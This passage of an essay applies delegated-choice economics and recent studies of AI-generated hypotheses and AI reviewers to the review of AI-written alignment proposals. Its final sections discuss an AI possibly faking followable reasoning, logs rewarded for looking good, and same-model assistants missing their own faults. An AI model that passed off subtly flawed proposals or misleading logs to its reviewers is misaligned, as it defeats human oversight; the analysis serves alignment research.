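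In the repair example, a single random test has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The best of ten tests overstates the repair's value by 1.54 on average, but the committee can subtract that. The remaining error has a standard deviation of 0.59, because the highest of ten normal errors varies less than a single error. After this correction, the contractor's best result is about as accurate as the average of three random tests, though less accurate than the average of all ten.

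The answer changes with other kinds of error. Suppose a test is exact nine times out of ten and otherwise reads 10 units too high. A result picked at random is right 90% of the time, but the highest of ten results is right only 35% of the time, so the committee can be much less sure of the true value from the highest result than from a random one.

The benefit also depends on knowing how many tests there were. If the committee knows only that there were either ten or a hundred, it can't tell whether to subtract 1.54 or 2.51.

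### Rival proposers

Courts deal with one-sided arguments by hearing both sides. In 1986, Milgrom and John Roberts examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the reviewer is sceptical and knows both what there is to know and what each party wants, because unravelling then brings the information out. If the reviewer is naive or poorly informed, competition isn't generally enough, but it can be when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because someone then gains from revealing each fact.

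The pump's manufacturer will readily offer evidence against the operators, and the operators will offer evidence against the bearing. But if the pump is too small for its job, the manufacturer who recommended it and the operators who ordered it may both prefer not to say so. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about courts. He thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when a question has only two sides, but many real questions have more.

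*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that adding proposers can make the reviewer worse off when disclosure costs money. Each party expects new information to bring the reviewer's opinion closer to its own, on average, so it has less reason to pay for disclosure if someone else may supply the information. The paper also finds that the effect can reverse when hiding or falsifying information costs money instead, with each party's openness encouraging the others to be open.

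### Choosing from a search that the reviewer can't see

So far the proposer has chosen what to say about a fixed candidate, but he may also choose the candidate. Armstrong and Vickers (2010), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, study a reviewer who announces in advance which projects she will permit. The proposer then picks his favourite permitted project from those available to him. She can check the project he picks but never sees the others.

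They began with company mergers. Suppose one merger would bring a firm 10 in profit and cost consumers 2, while another would bring the firm 6 and consumers 5. A regulator who wants the largest total prefers the second, at 11 against 8. But if she permits every merger with a positive total, the firm will propose the first, which earns it more. She does better by permitting only mergers that don't leave consumers worse off, even though she cares about profits too. However, if the first merger is the only one available, this stricter rule requires her to forbid it and forgo the total gain of 8.

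Armstrong and Vickers prove that if the proposer sometimes has more than one project to choose from, the best rule forbids some projects that would benefit the reviewer. She loses almost nothing by forbidding a project that is barely worthwhile, and doing so may lead the proposer to choose one that is clearly worthwhile. She should require a larger benefit to herself from projects that he likes more, and in most of the cases they analyze, she should also be stricter if he has more projects to choose from. But if he has to work to find projects, she may do best to permit some that are slightly bad for her, to encourage him to search.

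This works only if the reviewer keeps her word. Once the firm has proposed the first merger, she would gain by relenting, and firms that expect this will ignore her rule. Braun, Hahn and colleagues note in *Delegated Online Search* (2022) that committing in advance usually benefits the reviewer. A grant panel that must spend its budget by the end of the year may find it difficult to keep such a commitment.

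### At least half as good as searching alone

Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, asked how much the reviewer loses by delegating. In their main model, the proposer draws n candidates independently from a known distribution. Each candidate has one value for the reviewer and another for the proposer, both nonnegative. He shows her one, and she can only accept or reject it. If she rejects it, both get nothing.

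They prove that she can always choose a fixed threshold, accepting only candidates above it, so that on average she gets at least half of what she would get by examining all n candidates herself. (If candidates can tie in value, she may also have to accept those at the threshold.) The proof works whatever the proposer wants, as long as he never prefers rejection to acceptance.

The theorem comes from a problem about gambling. A gambler sees n prizes one at a time and must take or leave each before seeing the next. A prophet, who foresees them all, takes the largest. A *prophet inequality* bounds how far the gambler's average winnings fall below the prophet's. In 1984, Ester Samuel-Cahn showed that a gambler who takes the first prize above a suitable threshold wins, on average, at least half as much as the prophet, whatever order the prizes arrive in.

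The proposer's candidates can be listed in the order in which he likes them. He proposes the first one that passes the reviewer's threshold, just as the gambler takes the first prize above his own threshold. The proposer's preferences affect only the order, and the gambler's guarantee holds for every order.

The proof takes four steps:

1. Choose a threshold t that the best of the n candidates has a 50% chance of exceeding.
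2. A reviewer who searches alone gets, on average, at most t + S, where S is the sum of the average amounts by which each candidate exceeds t, counting zero when it doesn't.
3. A reviewer who delegates gets at least t half the time. She also gets a candidate's excess over t whenever no other candidate passes, because the proposer then has nothing else to offer. The others all fail at least half the time, whatever that candidate's value, so this adds at least S/2.
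4. Her total is therefore at least t/2 + S/2, which is half the limit in step 2.

No acceptance rule can guarantee the reviewer more than half of what she would get by searching alone. Suppose the proposer draws a thousand candidates, each worth 1 to the reviewer, except for a 1% chance that one of them is worth 100. He prefers the ordinary ones. Searching alone, she would average about 2. If she accepts everything, he shows her an ordinary candidate and she gets 1. If she accepts only the rare kind, she gets 100 one time in a hundred, which is also 1 on average. Research directions may also be mostly ordinary, with a rare one worth far more.

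The guarantee rises to about 63% if the proposer's preferences are independent of the reviewer's and ties have zero probability. If the reviewer can also see how much the proposer would gain, and demands more from candidates the proposer likes more, the guarantee approaches 74.5% as the number of candidates grows.

### Ten candidates between 0 and 1

Suppose a contractor draws ten possible repairs, each with a value to the committee that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The committee accepts only repairs worth at least t, and the contractor chooses among the acceptable ones for reasons unrelated to their value to the committee. The chance that at least one repair is acceptable is 1 − t¹⁰, and acceptable repairs have an average value of (1 + t)/2. The committee's average result is the product of the two.

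| Threshold | Chance that at least one repair passes | Average value of a repair that passes | Committee's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 99.9% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.72 | 96% | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 0.90 | 65% | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 0.933 | 50% | 0.97 | 0.48 |

The best threshold is about 0.72. If the committee could examine all ten repairs itself, it would average 0.91, so delegation with a good threshold loses less than a tenth of that value. The last row shows the threshold from the proof, which does worse here than no threshold. Its average is still more than half of 0.91, but a committee that knows the distribution should calculate its own threshold.

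Kleinberg and Kleinberg's rule requires the reviewer to know how many candidates the proposer drew, but not what he wants. They take this to suggest that it is more important for the reviewer to know how much effort the proposer made than how good the proposal is for him. The repair example supports this interpretation.

| What the contractor does | Result with a threshold of 0.72 | Result with the best threshold |
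|---|---|---|
| Draws 10, proposes the best for the committee | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Draws 10, ignores the committee's interests | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Draws 10, proposes the worst acceptable one | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Draws 2, ignores the committee's interests | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Draws 100, ignores the committee's interests | 0.86 | 0.97 |

A committee that sets its threshold at 0.72 does almost as well with a hostile contractor as with an indifferent one. If the contractor drew only two repairs when the committee expected ten, the committee gets half as much, and it would have done much better with a lower threshold. The model assumes the two sides have agreed on the number, but in practice a contractor who drew two can say he drew ten, so the committee would need some way to check.

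### When the reviewer can't see the true value

These results all assume that the reviewer can see what the proposed candidate is worth. Bechtel and Dughmi (2020) state this assumption in *Delegated Stochastic Probing* and defend it for cases such as hiring and mergers, where a CV or a detailed analysis can provide easily checked proof. Armstrong and Vickers assume slightly less, since they allow the outcome to be uncertain as long as both sides are equally well informed about the project when the proposer chooses it.

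A repair's value may not become clear for months, and the contractor may know more about it than the committee does. Suppose the threshold is still 0.72, but one in ten of the repairs below it looks good enough to pass because its defect is hidden. The contractor knows which repairs these are and prefers them because they are cheap to carry out.

| Repairs the contractor draws | Committee sees true values, contractor ignores its interests | Contractor can pass off defective repairs |
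|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.36 |

More searching helps the committee when it can see the repairs' true values, but otherwise it mostly gives the contractor more chances to find a defective repair that will pass. With twenty repairs, the committee does worse than if it had adopted one at random, and a higher threshold won't help if the defective repairs appear good enough to pass that too. Much of the harm comes from the contractor knowing which repairs are defective. If he couldn't tell either, and chose at random from the apparent successes among ten repairs, the committee would still average 0.75. Like the committee, reviewers of AI safety proposals often can't see the true value of what they are reviewing.

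Later work confirms that the assumption matters. According to the reading list *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025), Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart studied a reviewer who can't use the proposed option's value and can only allow or exclude options based on what she knows about their distributions. She can't guarantee any fixed share of what she would get by searching on her own. A simple rule achieves at least a third of what the best rule of this kind would, but that best rule may itself perform poorly.

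An obvious remedy is to let the reviewer pay to inspect candidates, as in a 2025 model by Hajiaghayi, Shin and two colleagues. She can inspect the proposed option and others, but the proposer may misreport an option's value if he thinks inspection is unlikely. Here too, the reviewer can't guarantee a fixed share of what she would get if she knew every value for free. But when the cost of delegating is either high or low, she can come within a constant factor of the best rule available to her.

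### Several proposers, costly searches and deadlines

Competition between proposers can help more when they offer candidates than when they make costly disclosures. In work that Hajiaghayi and Shin summarise, several proposers each offer one candidate and gain only if the reviewer chooses it, so a proposer who offers a mediocre candidate risks losing to a rival. Bechtel and Dughmi showed in 2025 that, if the proposers have similar sets of candidates, the reviewer's result can approach 100% of the ideal as the number of proposers grows. But the benefit depends heavily on how alike the proposers are and what they know about each other. These models also assume the reviewer can see each candidate's true value, so ten contractors who can all disguise the same defect may be no better than one.

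In Kleinberg and Kleinberg's second model, everyone knows the possible options and their values, but somebody has to pay to find out whether each is feasible. The reviewer again gets at least half of what she would get by searching alone, after subtracting the search costs. To apply her threshold, she now divides an option's investigation cost by its chance of being feasible and subtracts the result from the option's value. A repair that is worth 10, costs 1 to investigate and has a one-in-four chance of being feasible counts as 10 − 4, or 6.

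The guarantee can disappear if the proposer must decide on each candidate before seeing the next, as a recruiter must when applicants won't wait. Braun and colleagues give a two-round example.

| Round | Probability | Value to the proposer | Value to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 25% | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 75% | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 25% | 16 | 4 |

A reviewer searching alone would take the candidate worth 8 to her if it appeared and otherwise wait for one worth 4, averaging 5. If a proposer knows that the reviewer will accept the candidate worth 16 to him, he always waits for it, even when he has already found the one worth 8 to her, and she averages at most 4. Her best rule is to refuse the candidate he prefers, although it is worth as much to her as the other one in its round. This raises her average to 4.25.

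The problem gets much worse with more rounds and larger differences between candidates in what the proposer stands to gain. In the worst case, the reviewer's share of what she could get alone shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. Letting the proposer look k rounds ahead, or offer k candidates, raises that share only to the order of k/n. The loss is smaller if his gains don't vary much between candidates, or if they stay roughly in proportion to hers.

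A reviewer facing a single proposer must also know how good candidates usually are. Hajiaghayi and Shin note that no rule that ignores the distribution of candidates' values can guarantee her any fixed share of the ideal result. A threshold of 0.72, for example, would reject every repair if none were worth more than 0.5. If she deals with the same proposer repeatedly, she can estimate the distribution from his past proposals, but he may choose them to influence her next threshold. Hajiaghayi, Shin and two colleagues have designed rules that let her learn even from a proposer who plans ahead like this, if the values meet certain conditions.

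## What is known about the hypotheses AI systems propose

A reviewer who takes hypotheses from a language model also needs to know what the model's proposals are usually like. Researchers have measured how varied these proposals are, how often they turn out to be true, and how well people and other models can judge them. Many of the figures describe models that newer ones have replaced.

### Similar ideas from different models

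For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026), Bao, Wu and colleagues collected 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, from archives that common training datasets leave out. They used a language model to extract each paper's puzzle, background and hypotheses. They discarded any puzzle or background that revealed the paper's hypotheses, then asked 26 models, all from 2025 or earlier, to propose hypotheses from what remained. Nineteen were ordinary chat models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Five were *reasoning models*, such as o3 and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, and two were agents that search the web.

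Bao and colleagues compared the hypotheses using software that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Among hypotheses for the same paper, those from chat models were the most alike. The reasoning models' hypotheses were less alike and covered a wider range, though the data did not settle whether that range is wider than scientists' own. Bao and colleagues call the chat models a "hivemind", a term that *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) had already used for the similarity of different models' answers to open-ended questions.

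The study found no evidence that models from the same company were more alike than models from different companies. A committee that asks chat models from four companies why its bearing keeps failing therefore shouldn't treat them as four independent sources of hypotheses. But the software probably detects differences in topic better than differences in claims. It would produce similar lists of numbers for "high load wears out the bearing" and "high load does not wear out the bearing", although they contradict each other.

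Asking the same model again also produces fewer new ideas than one might expect. In one of Yang and Shi's experiments, 24 runs of Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced 240 claims, only 93 of them distinct. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes a system that Pal and colleagues ran for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, the system was still adding concepts and finding connections between them, but the new concepts no longer took it any farther from its starting point.

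### Missing null hypotheses

A *null hypothesis* is the claim that there is no effect, relationship or difference. Null hypotheses were rare in the preprints and even rarer in the output of every model that Bao and colleagues studied, including the agents that could search the web. The paper's abstract overstates this result by saying that no model proposes null hypotheses spontaneously. Bao and colleagues suggest that models learn this tendency from the scientific literature, where null results are scarce because scientists often leave them unpublished.

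The comparison is not quite even, though, because the human hypotheses came from finished papers, whose authors had seen their data, while the models had no results to look at. An author who found no effect could write the paper as if she had expected none. Some of the gap may therefore reflect hypothesising after the results are known. A reviewer who relies on these models may still need to add the null hypotheses herself. For the pump, one would be that the grooves are unrelated to the failures.

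Bao and colleagues also examined almost 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of papers whose abstracts contain no null claim had been falling, but it rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In medicine, the range of topics widened at first and then narrowed. Hao and colleagues likewise concluded in a 2026 *Nature* paper that AI tools increase scientists' impact but narrow the focus of science. The results are not fully independent, because the two papers share an author, James Evans, and Bao and colleagues used the *Nature* paper's software to detect AI use. The timing alone also cannot show that language models caused the change, since medical research shifted for other reasons as the pandemic receded.

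### How often the proposals are true

For several years, researchers mostly evaluated AI-generated ideas by asking experts for their opinions. Si, Yang and Hashimoto found in 2024 that expert reviewers rated ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human researchers, but somewhat less feasible. In a 2025 study, they had researchers carry out ideas of both kinds, and ratings of the AI ideas fell more than ratings of the human ones. The models were much weaker than current ones, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about ratings of untested ideas.

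Laboratory successes are also hard to interpret, because somebody has usually chosen what to test. Google's Co-Scientist, for example, generates and ranks biomedical hypotheses, some of which researchers have tested in the laboratory. DeBardeleben notes that experts chose which ones to test. The results therefore reflect both the system's proposals and the experts' judgment, and they provide little evidence about the proposals the experts did not choose.

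Yang and Shi avoided this problem by using complete tables of results. The main table, NAS-Bench-201, gives the measured accuracy of every small image-recognition network possible with a fixed set of parts. A typical claim is that changing one connection in the network helps more when another connection is missing. It counts as true if the difference is in the stated direction and at least two percentage points on each of three sets of images. Of the 1,740 possible claims, 198 are true. A second table, HPOBench, covers the settings used to train a network, and 41 of its 296 possible claims are true.

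Take the odds that a claim proposed by a model is true, and divide them by the odds that a claim chosen at random from all possible claims is true. The result is an average likelihood ratio, which measures how many times as likely a true claim is to be proposed as a false one. The engineer's factor of 6 is the same quantity.

| Model, asked directly for ten claims | True, NAS-Bench-201 | Likelihood ratio | True, HPOBench | Likelihood ratio |
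|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 79% | 29 | 82% | 28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87% | 52 | 90% | 56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69% | 17 | 89% | 50 |

These models are not blind generators. But both tables are public, so the models may have seen them, or papers about them, during training. Many of the true claims are also fairly obvious to anyone who knows the field. The ratios could be much closer to 1 for questions nobody has answered yet.

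### Choosing among a model's own proposals

Yang and Shi therefore gave more credit for true claims that other models rated less likely. They had the other models estimate the probability that each possible claim was true, then adjusted these estimates to match how often such claims are true. If the adjusted probability is 60%, a claim scores 0.4 if it is true and −0.6 if it is false. The sum of the scores is how many more true claims a set contains than expected from the adjusted probabilities.

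An automatic optimizer suggested a new selection rule for Sonnet. Under this rule, Sonnet drafts 30 claims, then keeps ten that it considers at least 55% likely but expects other models to rate below 50%. Yang and Shi preregistered tests of the rule and ran it 24 times on NAS-Bench-201.

| Selection rule | Share true | True claims beyond expectation, per run |
|---|---|---|
| Ask directly for ten claims | 79% | 1.10 |
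| Draft 30, keep ten at random | not reported | 1.32 |
| Draft 30, keep the ten most likely to be true | 82% | 0.91 |
| Draft 30, keep ten that Sonnet believes but expects others to doubt | 83% | 2.87 |

The new rule beat direct questioning by 1.77 claims per run. Its advantage over keeping the most likely claims comes partly from the scoring method, because a true claim that everyone expected adds little to the score. The rule also beat a random choice from the same drafts, which is a fairer comparison.

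The 90% interval for the gain of 1.77 is 1.30 to 2.25 if only the runs vary, but widens to 0.38 to 3.30 after allowing for the same few claims recurring in many runs. Yang and Shi also replaced the other models' estimates with Sonnet's own, which they had collected separately. The rule still did better, by 1.25 claims per run, but this gain was no longer statistically significant after allowing for recurring claims. The rule may therefore only reveal what Sonnet would have said if asked about each claim in turn.

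It is also unclear why the rule works. In separate estimates, Sonnet gave at least 55% to only 27% of the claims it had kept and to 45% of those it had dropped, so it was apparently not following the instruction as written. When Yang and Shi applied the same rule to GPT-6 Astra's claims, it helped on NAS-Bench-201 but not on HPOBench.

In another experiment, the models could run 100 quick tests before proposing anything. This raised the share of GPT-6 Astra's claims that were true from 89% to 94% on HPOBench, but lowered it from 69% to 50% on NAS-Bench-201, where Sonnet's share also fell, from 79% to 45%. Each NAS-Bench-201 test altered a single network, and the result often reflected a peculiarity of that network. Sonnet overfitted to these results, like the analyst who chose the cubic. Its claims were true 56% of the time when the tests supported its earlier opinion, but only 24% when they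 contradicted it.

Yang and Shi's first measure of surprise was badly designed, and preregistering their tests didn't prevent the error. They asked the other models only for the probability that an effect was higher under some condition, and counted the remainder as the probability that it was lower, even though the remainder included the possibility of no difference. A model that gave 25% to "higher", 5% to "lower" and 70% to "no difference" would have counted as giving 75% to "lower", so a true claim that the effect was lower could hardly ever look surprising. Preregistered tests using this measure confirmed that running experiments helped Claude models find surprising truths. Most of that benefit disappeared when Yang and Shi asked about all three possibilities.

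### AI reviewers and AI-written proposals

Few reviewers have a complete table of answers to check a proposal against, so most must judge it by reading it. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, compared human and AI reviewers on the same proposals. For each of eight research projects, a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher who worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan. Three models from mid-2025 (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3) each wrote another from the same title, background and goal. Four scientists and two newer models then scored all 32 plans from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them.

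| Author of the plan | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researcher | 3.52 | 3.59 | 3.47 |
| AI model (average of three) | 3.51 | 4.47 | 4.41 |

Both AI reviewers preferred the AI-written plans, on average, in all eight projects, while the human panel preferred the human plan in five. Both AI reviewers gave ChatGPT's plans the highest scores, so they did not favour models from their own company. Removing the author's name did little to hide a plan's origin. Both AI reviewers identified it correctly for every plan, and human reviewers recognised 79% of the AI-written plans and 72% of the human ones.

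This looks like a preference for a style of writing, since the gap exceeded one point for clarity and for the planning of data and tools but was only 0.6 to 0.8 for the choice of methods and for feasibility. But nobody carried out the plans, so the AI reviewers may have noticed real merits that the scientists missed. The sample is also small, and the human reviewers, who were among the paper's authors, often disagreed. In a related study of real conference reviews, Sharma, Joachims and Dean found that AI-assisted reviews seemed lenient towards AI-assisted papers, but that the apparent leniency disappeared once they accounted for the papers' quality.

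### Statements of AI use

Conferences increasingly require authors to say how they used AI. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this statement alone affects an AI reviewer. The researchers took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, and replaced each paper's statement with versions ranging from one that reported no AI use to one that said AI wrote the entire paper. Six AI reviewers produced 23,652 reviews, each with a score from 0 to 10.

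Statements that AI had helped with writing, code or research advice made no significant difference. The table shows the effect of two stronger statements when the reviewers gave a rating without writing a review. The middle column is for the statement that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments and drafted the paper while the authors checked each step.

| Reviewer | Average rating with no AI use | Change if an AI agent did the research | Change if AI did everything |
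|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, a decision model | 8.43 | −0.11 | −2.42 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.95 | −0.13 (not significant) | −0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.29 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.08 | −0.14 (not significant) | −4.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.73 | −0.09 (not significant) | −0.42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 6.60 | −0.48 | −0.52 |

A small penalty can still change whether a paper is accepted. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers according to a single AI reviewer. When one accepted paper disclosed that an agent had done the research, the reviewers with a significant penalty rejected it 8 to 18 percentage points more often than when they reviewed it again without the disclosure. The choice of reviewer mattered more than the disclosure. Haiku rated 7% of the papers worth accepting and Jev rated 99%.

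Leysen and colleagues call the penalty a bias because the papers were otherwise identical and a reviewer should examine the work itself. But a paper's origin can be evidence about it, and the audit by Luo and colleagues gives some reason to be wary of results that an AI agent selected. A justified penalty would depend on how often such papers turn out to be wrong, and there is no sign that the reviewers used such an estimate. Flash deducted 4.12 points for an AI author when it gave only a rating, but 0.51 when it wrote a review first. A penalty also gives authors a reason to understate what the AI did.

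### Judging an idea from its text

Even a judge with no bias for or against AI may lack the information to evaluate an idea from its text alone. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) compared 26 pairs of ideas, each consisting of an idea that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite. A judge who read only the final text rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs, and letting the judge look up related papers didn't prevent this. The judge therefore favoured the tested version in at most 16 pairs, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in six. Some of the rewrites may have been better ideas, but the judge had no results to show it.

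Human experts don't provide a firm standard either. Li and Chen note that the experts in the 2024 study by Si and colleagues agreed on only 56.1% of rankings, when chance alone would give 50%. Reviewers of complete papers at two large machine-learning conferences agreed on 66.0% and 71.9%.

Bao and colleagues asked preprint authors to rate five AI-generated hypotheses about their own papers, and received 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists. Bao's team picked the five that differed most in meaning, so the ratings don't describe a typical sample of what the models wrote. The scientists were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own, and thought them more likely to be true. This preference, which Bao and colleagues treat as a bias, may be partly justified, since the scientists had already tested their own hypotheses.

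Scores from three AI judges correlated with the scientists' ratings at 0.35 at most. When asked which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated higher, the judges were right 53% to 61% of the time, and rewording the question could change their answers. A small model that Bao and colleagues trained on the ratings did better, at 62% to 69% for biology. However, it predicts what scientists will think of a hypothesis, not whether the hypothesis is true.

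AI judges' ratings contain some information about truth. Before optimizing anything, Yang and Shi compared a judge's ratings with measured results in 72 runs. The judge's quality rating rose with the number of true claims in a set (a correlation of 0.53), but its novelty rating fell as the other models' estimates of the claims' probability rose (−0.58). This helps explain why fewer claims were true after the optimizer revised the instructions to raise the judge's ratings. The revised instructions banned two kinds of claim as too obvious to experts, and those were the kinds most often true.

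### Mathematics

Reviewers are in a much better position when they can check the answer itself. One example is the search for the largest network in which each point has at most a given number of links and any point can be reached from any other within a given number of steps. Mathematicians maintain a table of records for 126 versions of the problem. DeBardeleben counts 192 new records between January and 7 October 2026, in 80 of the 126 versions, and warns that this doesn't prove AI caused the increase. A computer can check each record by counting links and steps, so reviewers don't need to know who found the network or how many attempts failed first.

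Proofs can come close to this standard if they are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Picking the most convincing of a thousand ordinary proofs risks picking the one with the best-hidden mistake, but a proof that passes Lean's check is valid however many others failed. Lean checks the proof against a formal statement, so a person still has to confirm that this statement means the same as the original problem. The check also doesn't show that the result is new or worth having.

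*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a case study in which researchers applied Google's Gemini to 700 conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős that Thomas Bloom's online database listed as open. An AI screened the attempts, and human experts evaluated those that remained.

| Stage | Conjectures | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Addressed, according to the experts | 13 | 1.9% |
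| Already solved in published work that Gemini located | 8 | 1.1% |
| Solved by Gemini in a way that seems to be new | 5 | 0.7% |

More than half of the successes therefore showed only that the database had wrongly labeled a solved problem "open." That label was already known to be unreliable. In a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke list ten Erdős problems for which they found published solutions that the database had missed. They add that mathematicians have wasted much effort on problems that somebody had already solved. Finding an old solution is useful, but it is weak evidence of a model's ability to produce a new one.

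Formal verification doesn't remove this uncertainty. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved several Erdős problems in January 2026, and that another AI system, Harmonic's Aristotle, formalized the proofs in Lean. One of the problems, number 397, had appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Problem 728 was open, but it was minor and could be solved with known methods. An AI system that works through a long list will tend to solve the problems that are easy or wrongly listed as open first, so its early successes are a poor guide to how it will do on the rest.

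In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to DeBardeleben, the company had given the model about 4,000 open problems and grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. Many of the proofs have Lean versions, but the rest may contain errors. Even when Lean has checked a result, mathematicians still need to compare the formal statement with the original problem and search the literature for earlier solutions. For the other results, they also have to check the proofs. How often the model is right still matters because people can miss mistakes.

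## AI-generated safety proposals

Nobody has a way to check a plan for making an AI system safe as a computer checks a Lean proof, line by line. Such plans come from *alignment* research, which tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. In 2022 the alignment researcher Jan Leike argued in *A minimal viable product for alignment* that people needn't solve alignment once and for all, because they could build a less ambitious system that helps them find better alignment techniques. Readers of the forum LessWrong disagreed in response about whether anyone could tell such a system's good proposals from its bad ones.

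### Counting the proposals that look good

One reader considered all texts 10,000 bits long, or about 1,250 characters. Perhaps 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them are coherent English. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ of these are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ of the promising ones are right. A promising proposal picked at random then has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of being right, or about one in 10³⁰. Another comment makes the same argument without these figures. Each extra complicated requirement removes nearly everything from a very large set of texts, so proposals that look good and are good must be far rarer than those that merely look good.

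On these figures, looking promising is very strong evidence that a proposal is right, but a promising proposal is still very unlikely to be right. If all the right proposals look promising, a coherent text starts with a 2⁻⁹⁰⁰ chance of being right, and looking promising multiplies its odds by 2⁸⁰⁰, which leaves it 100 bits short of even odds. A reviewer can't make up the difference by judging appearance again, because all 2²⁰⁰ proposals have already passed that test. The reader who proposed the figures concluded that the other 100 bits have to come from somewhere else.

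The chance that a good-looking plan is right depends on how reliable its author is. If a plan has 100 steps, and each step has a sound version and a faulty version that looks just as sound, then there are 2¹⁰⁰ good-looking versions of the plan and only one is right. An author who tosses a coin at each step will almost never write the right one. An author who gets each step right 99% of the time will write it 37% of the time, even though the number of good-looking wrong plans is the same.

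In general, the odds that a promising proposal is right are

(number of right ones / number of wrong ones) × (average chance of proposing each right one / average chance of proposing each wrong one)

The count gives only the first fraction. That is enough to reach a conclusion if the second fraction is close to 1, meaning the generator draws almost uniformly from everything that looks good. Neither researchers nor language models write proposals that way. But the argument shows how much a reviewer who can't see the faults is relying on the generator.

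### Whether the count condemns human proposals too

Someone in the discussion objected that the argument applies equally to people. If nearly all promising proposals are wrong, then nearly everything researchers write in good faith should be persuasive and wrong, however able they are. The objector thought this was partly true, but took the fact that ability made no difference as a sign that the count had missed the important considerations. This is a good objection to the count on its own, because ability would appear in the second fraction.

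The reply was that people trust human proposals partly because of how their authors arrived at them. Authors can observe some of their own reasoning, and careful ones can explain enough of it for others to check. People find it harder to invent a whole train of thought than a conclusion. An AI system might reason so differently from people that faking a line of reasoning they can follow could be easier for it than using one. Another reader added that human authors make honest mistakes but are unlikely to have chosen those mistakes because they looked safe.

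This reply defends human proposals by giving up the uniform draw. It also overstates how much authors know about themselves, since a tired researcher may not know which step she got wrong. An AI system's process is also partly visible. Logs helped reveal bad selection by the AI scientist systems, and many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. But a log helps only if it reflects what the system did, and if developers reward a system for logs that look good, the same doubts apply to the logs.

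### Recognising good work

The longest dispute in *A minimal viable product for alignment* was over whether good alignment work is easier to recognise than to produce. One side said that recognising good work is much easier than producing it in mathematics, physics and computer science, and that alignment is probably somewhere between those fields and ones where everything rests on complicated judgements. The other side answered that recognition is easy only where people have precise definitions of what they are looking for, which alignment doesn't have yet. The first side replied that good definitions are also easier to recognise than to invent.

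Both sides used cryptography as an example. A sceptic guessed that people had spent about ten times as long learning what makes a cipher secure as they then spent using that knowledge to design AES, a widely used cipher. Nobody can yet prove that AES is secure. An optimist thought it was still clearly easier to recognise a good cipher, or a successful attack on one, than to devise either.

They could both be right, because one task can be easier than another and still be too hard to do reliably. Suppose one proposal in a hundred is right. If a reviewer accepts all the right ones and a tenth of the wrong ones, only about 9% of the proposals she accepts will be right. If she instead rejects half of the right ones but accepts only one in 10,000 of the wrong ones, about 98% will be right. Leike replied in the discussion that rejecting good proposals does little harm if a machine can easily produce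 more, so the reviewer mainly has to avoid accepting bad ones. He thought that unaided people probably couldn't do this, though he wasn't certain that they would fail with the first useful systems.

Longer reviews should help. One reader guessed that 2³⁰⁰ wrong proposals might survive the quick checks used in training, 2²⁵⁰ a day of expert review, 2²⁰⁰ a month and 2¹⁵⁰ five years. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ right proposals, one drawn uniformly from those that survive five years of review would still have only about a one in 10¹⁵ chance of being right. However, the generator would need to supply 50 bits of selection towards the truth, compared with 200 after only the quick checks.

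Leike was more hopeful about reviewers who have AI assistants to point out flaws. The table again uses the plan with 100 steps, on the assumption that an assisted reviewer finds each flaw nine times out of ten and rejects any plan in which she finds one.

| Author's chance of getting each step right | Chance that the whole plan is right | Chance that it is right if it passes assisted review |
|---|---|---|
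| 50% | 1 in 10³⁰ | 1 in 14,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 38,000 | 33% |
| 99% | 37% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99% |

Assistance helps a great deal with a mediocre author's plans, but it can't make up for an author whose choices are no better than coin tosses. These figures also assume that the assistant is equally likely to notice every fault. If the assistant is a copy of the model that wrote the plan, it may miss exactly the faults that model made.

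### Imitation and approval

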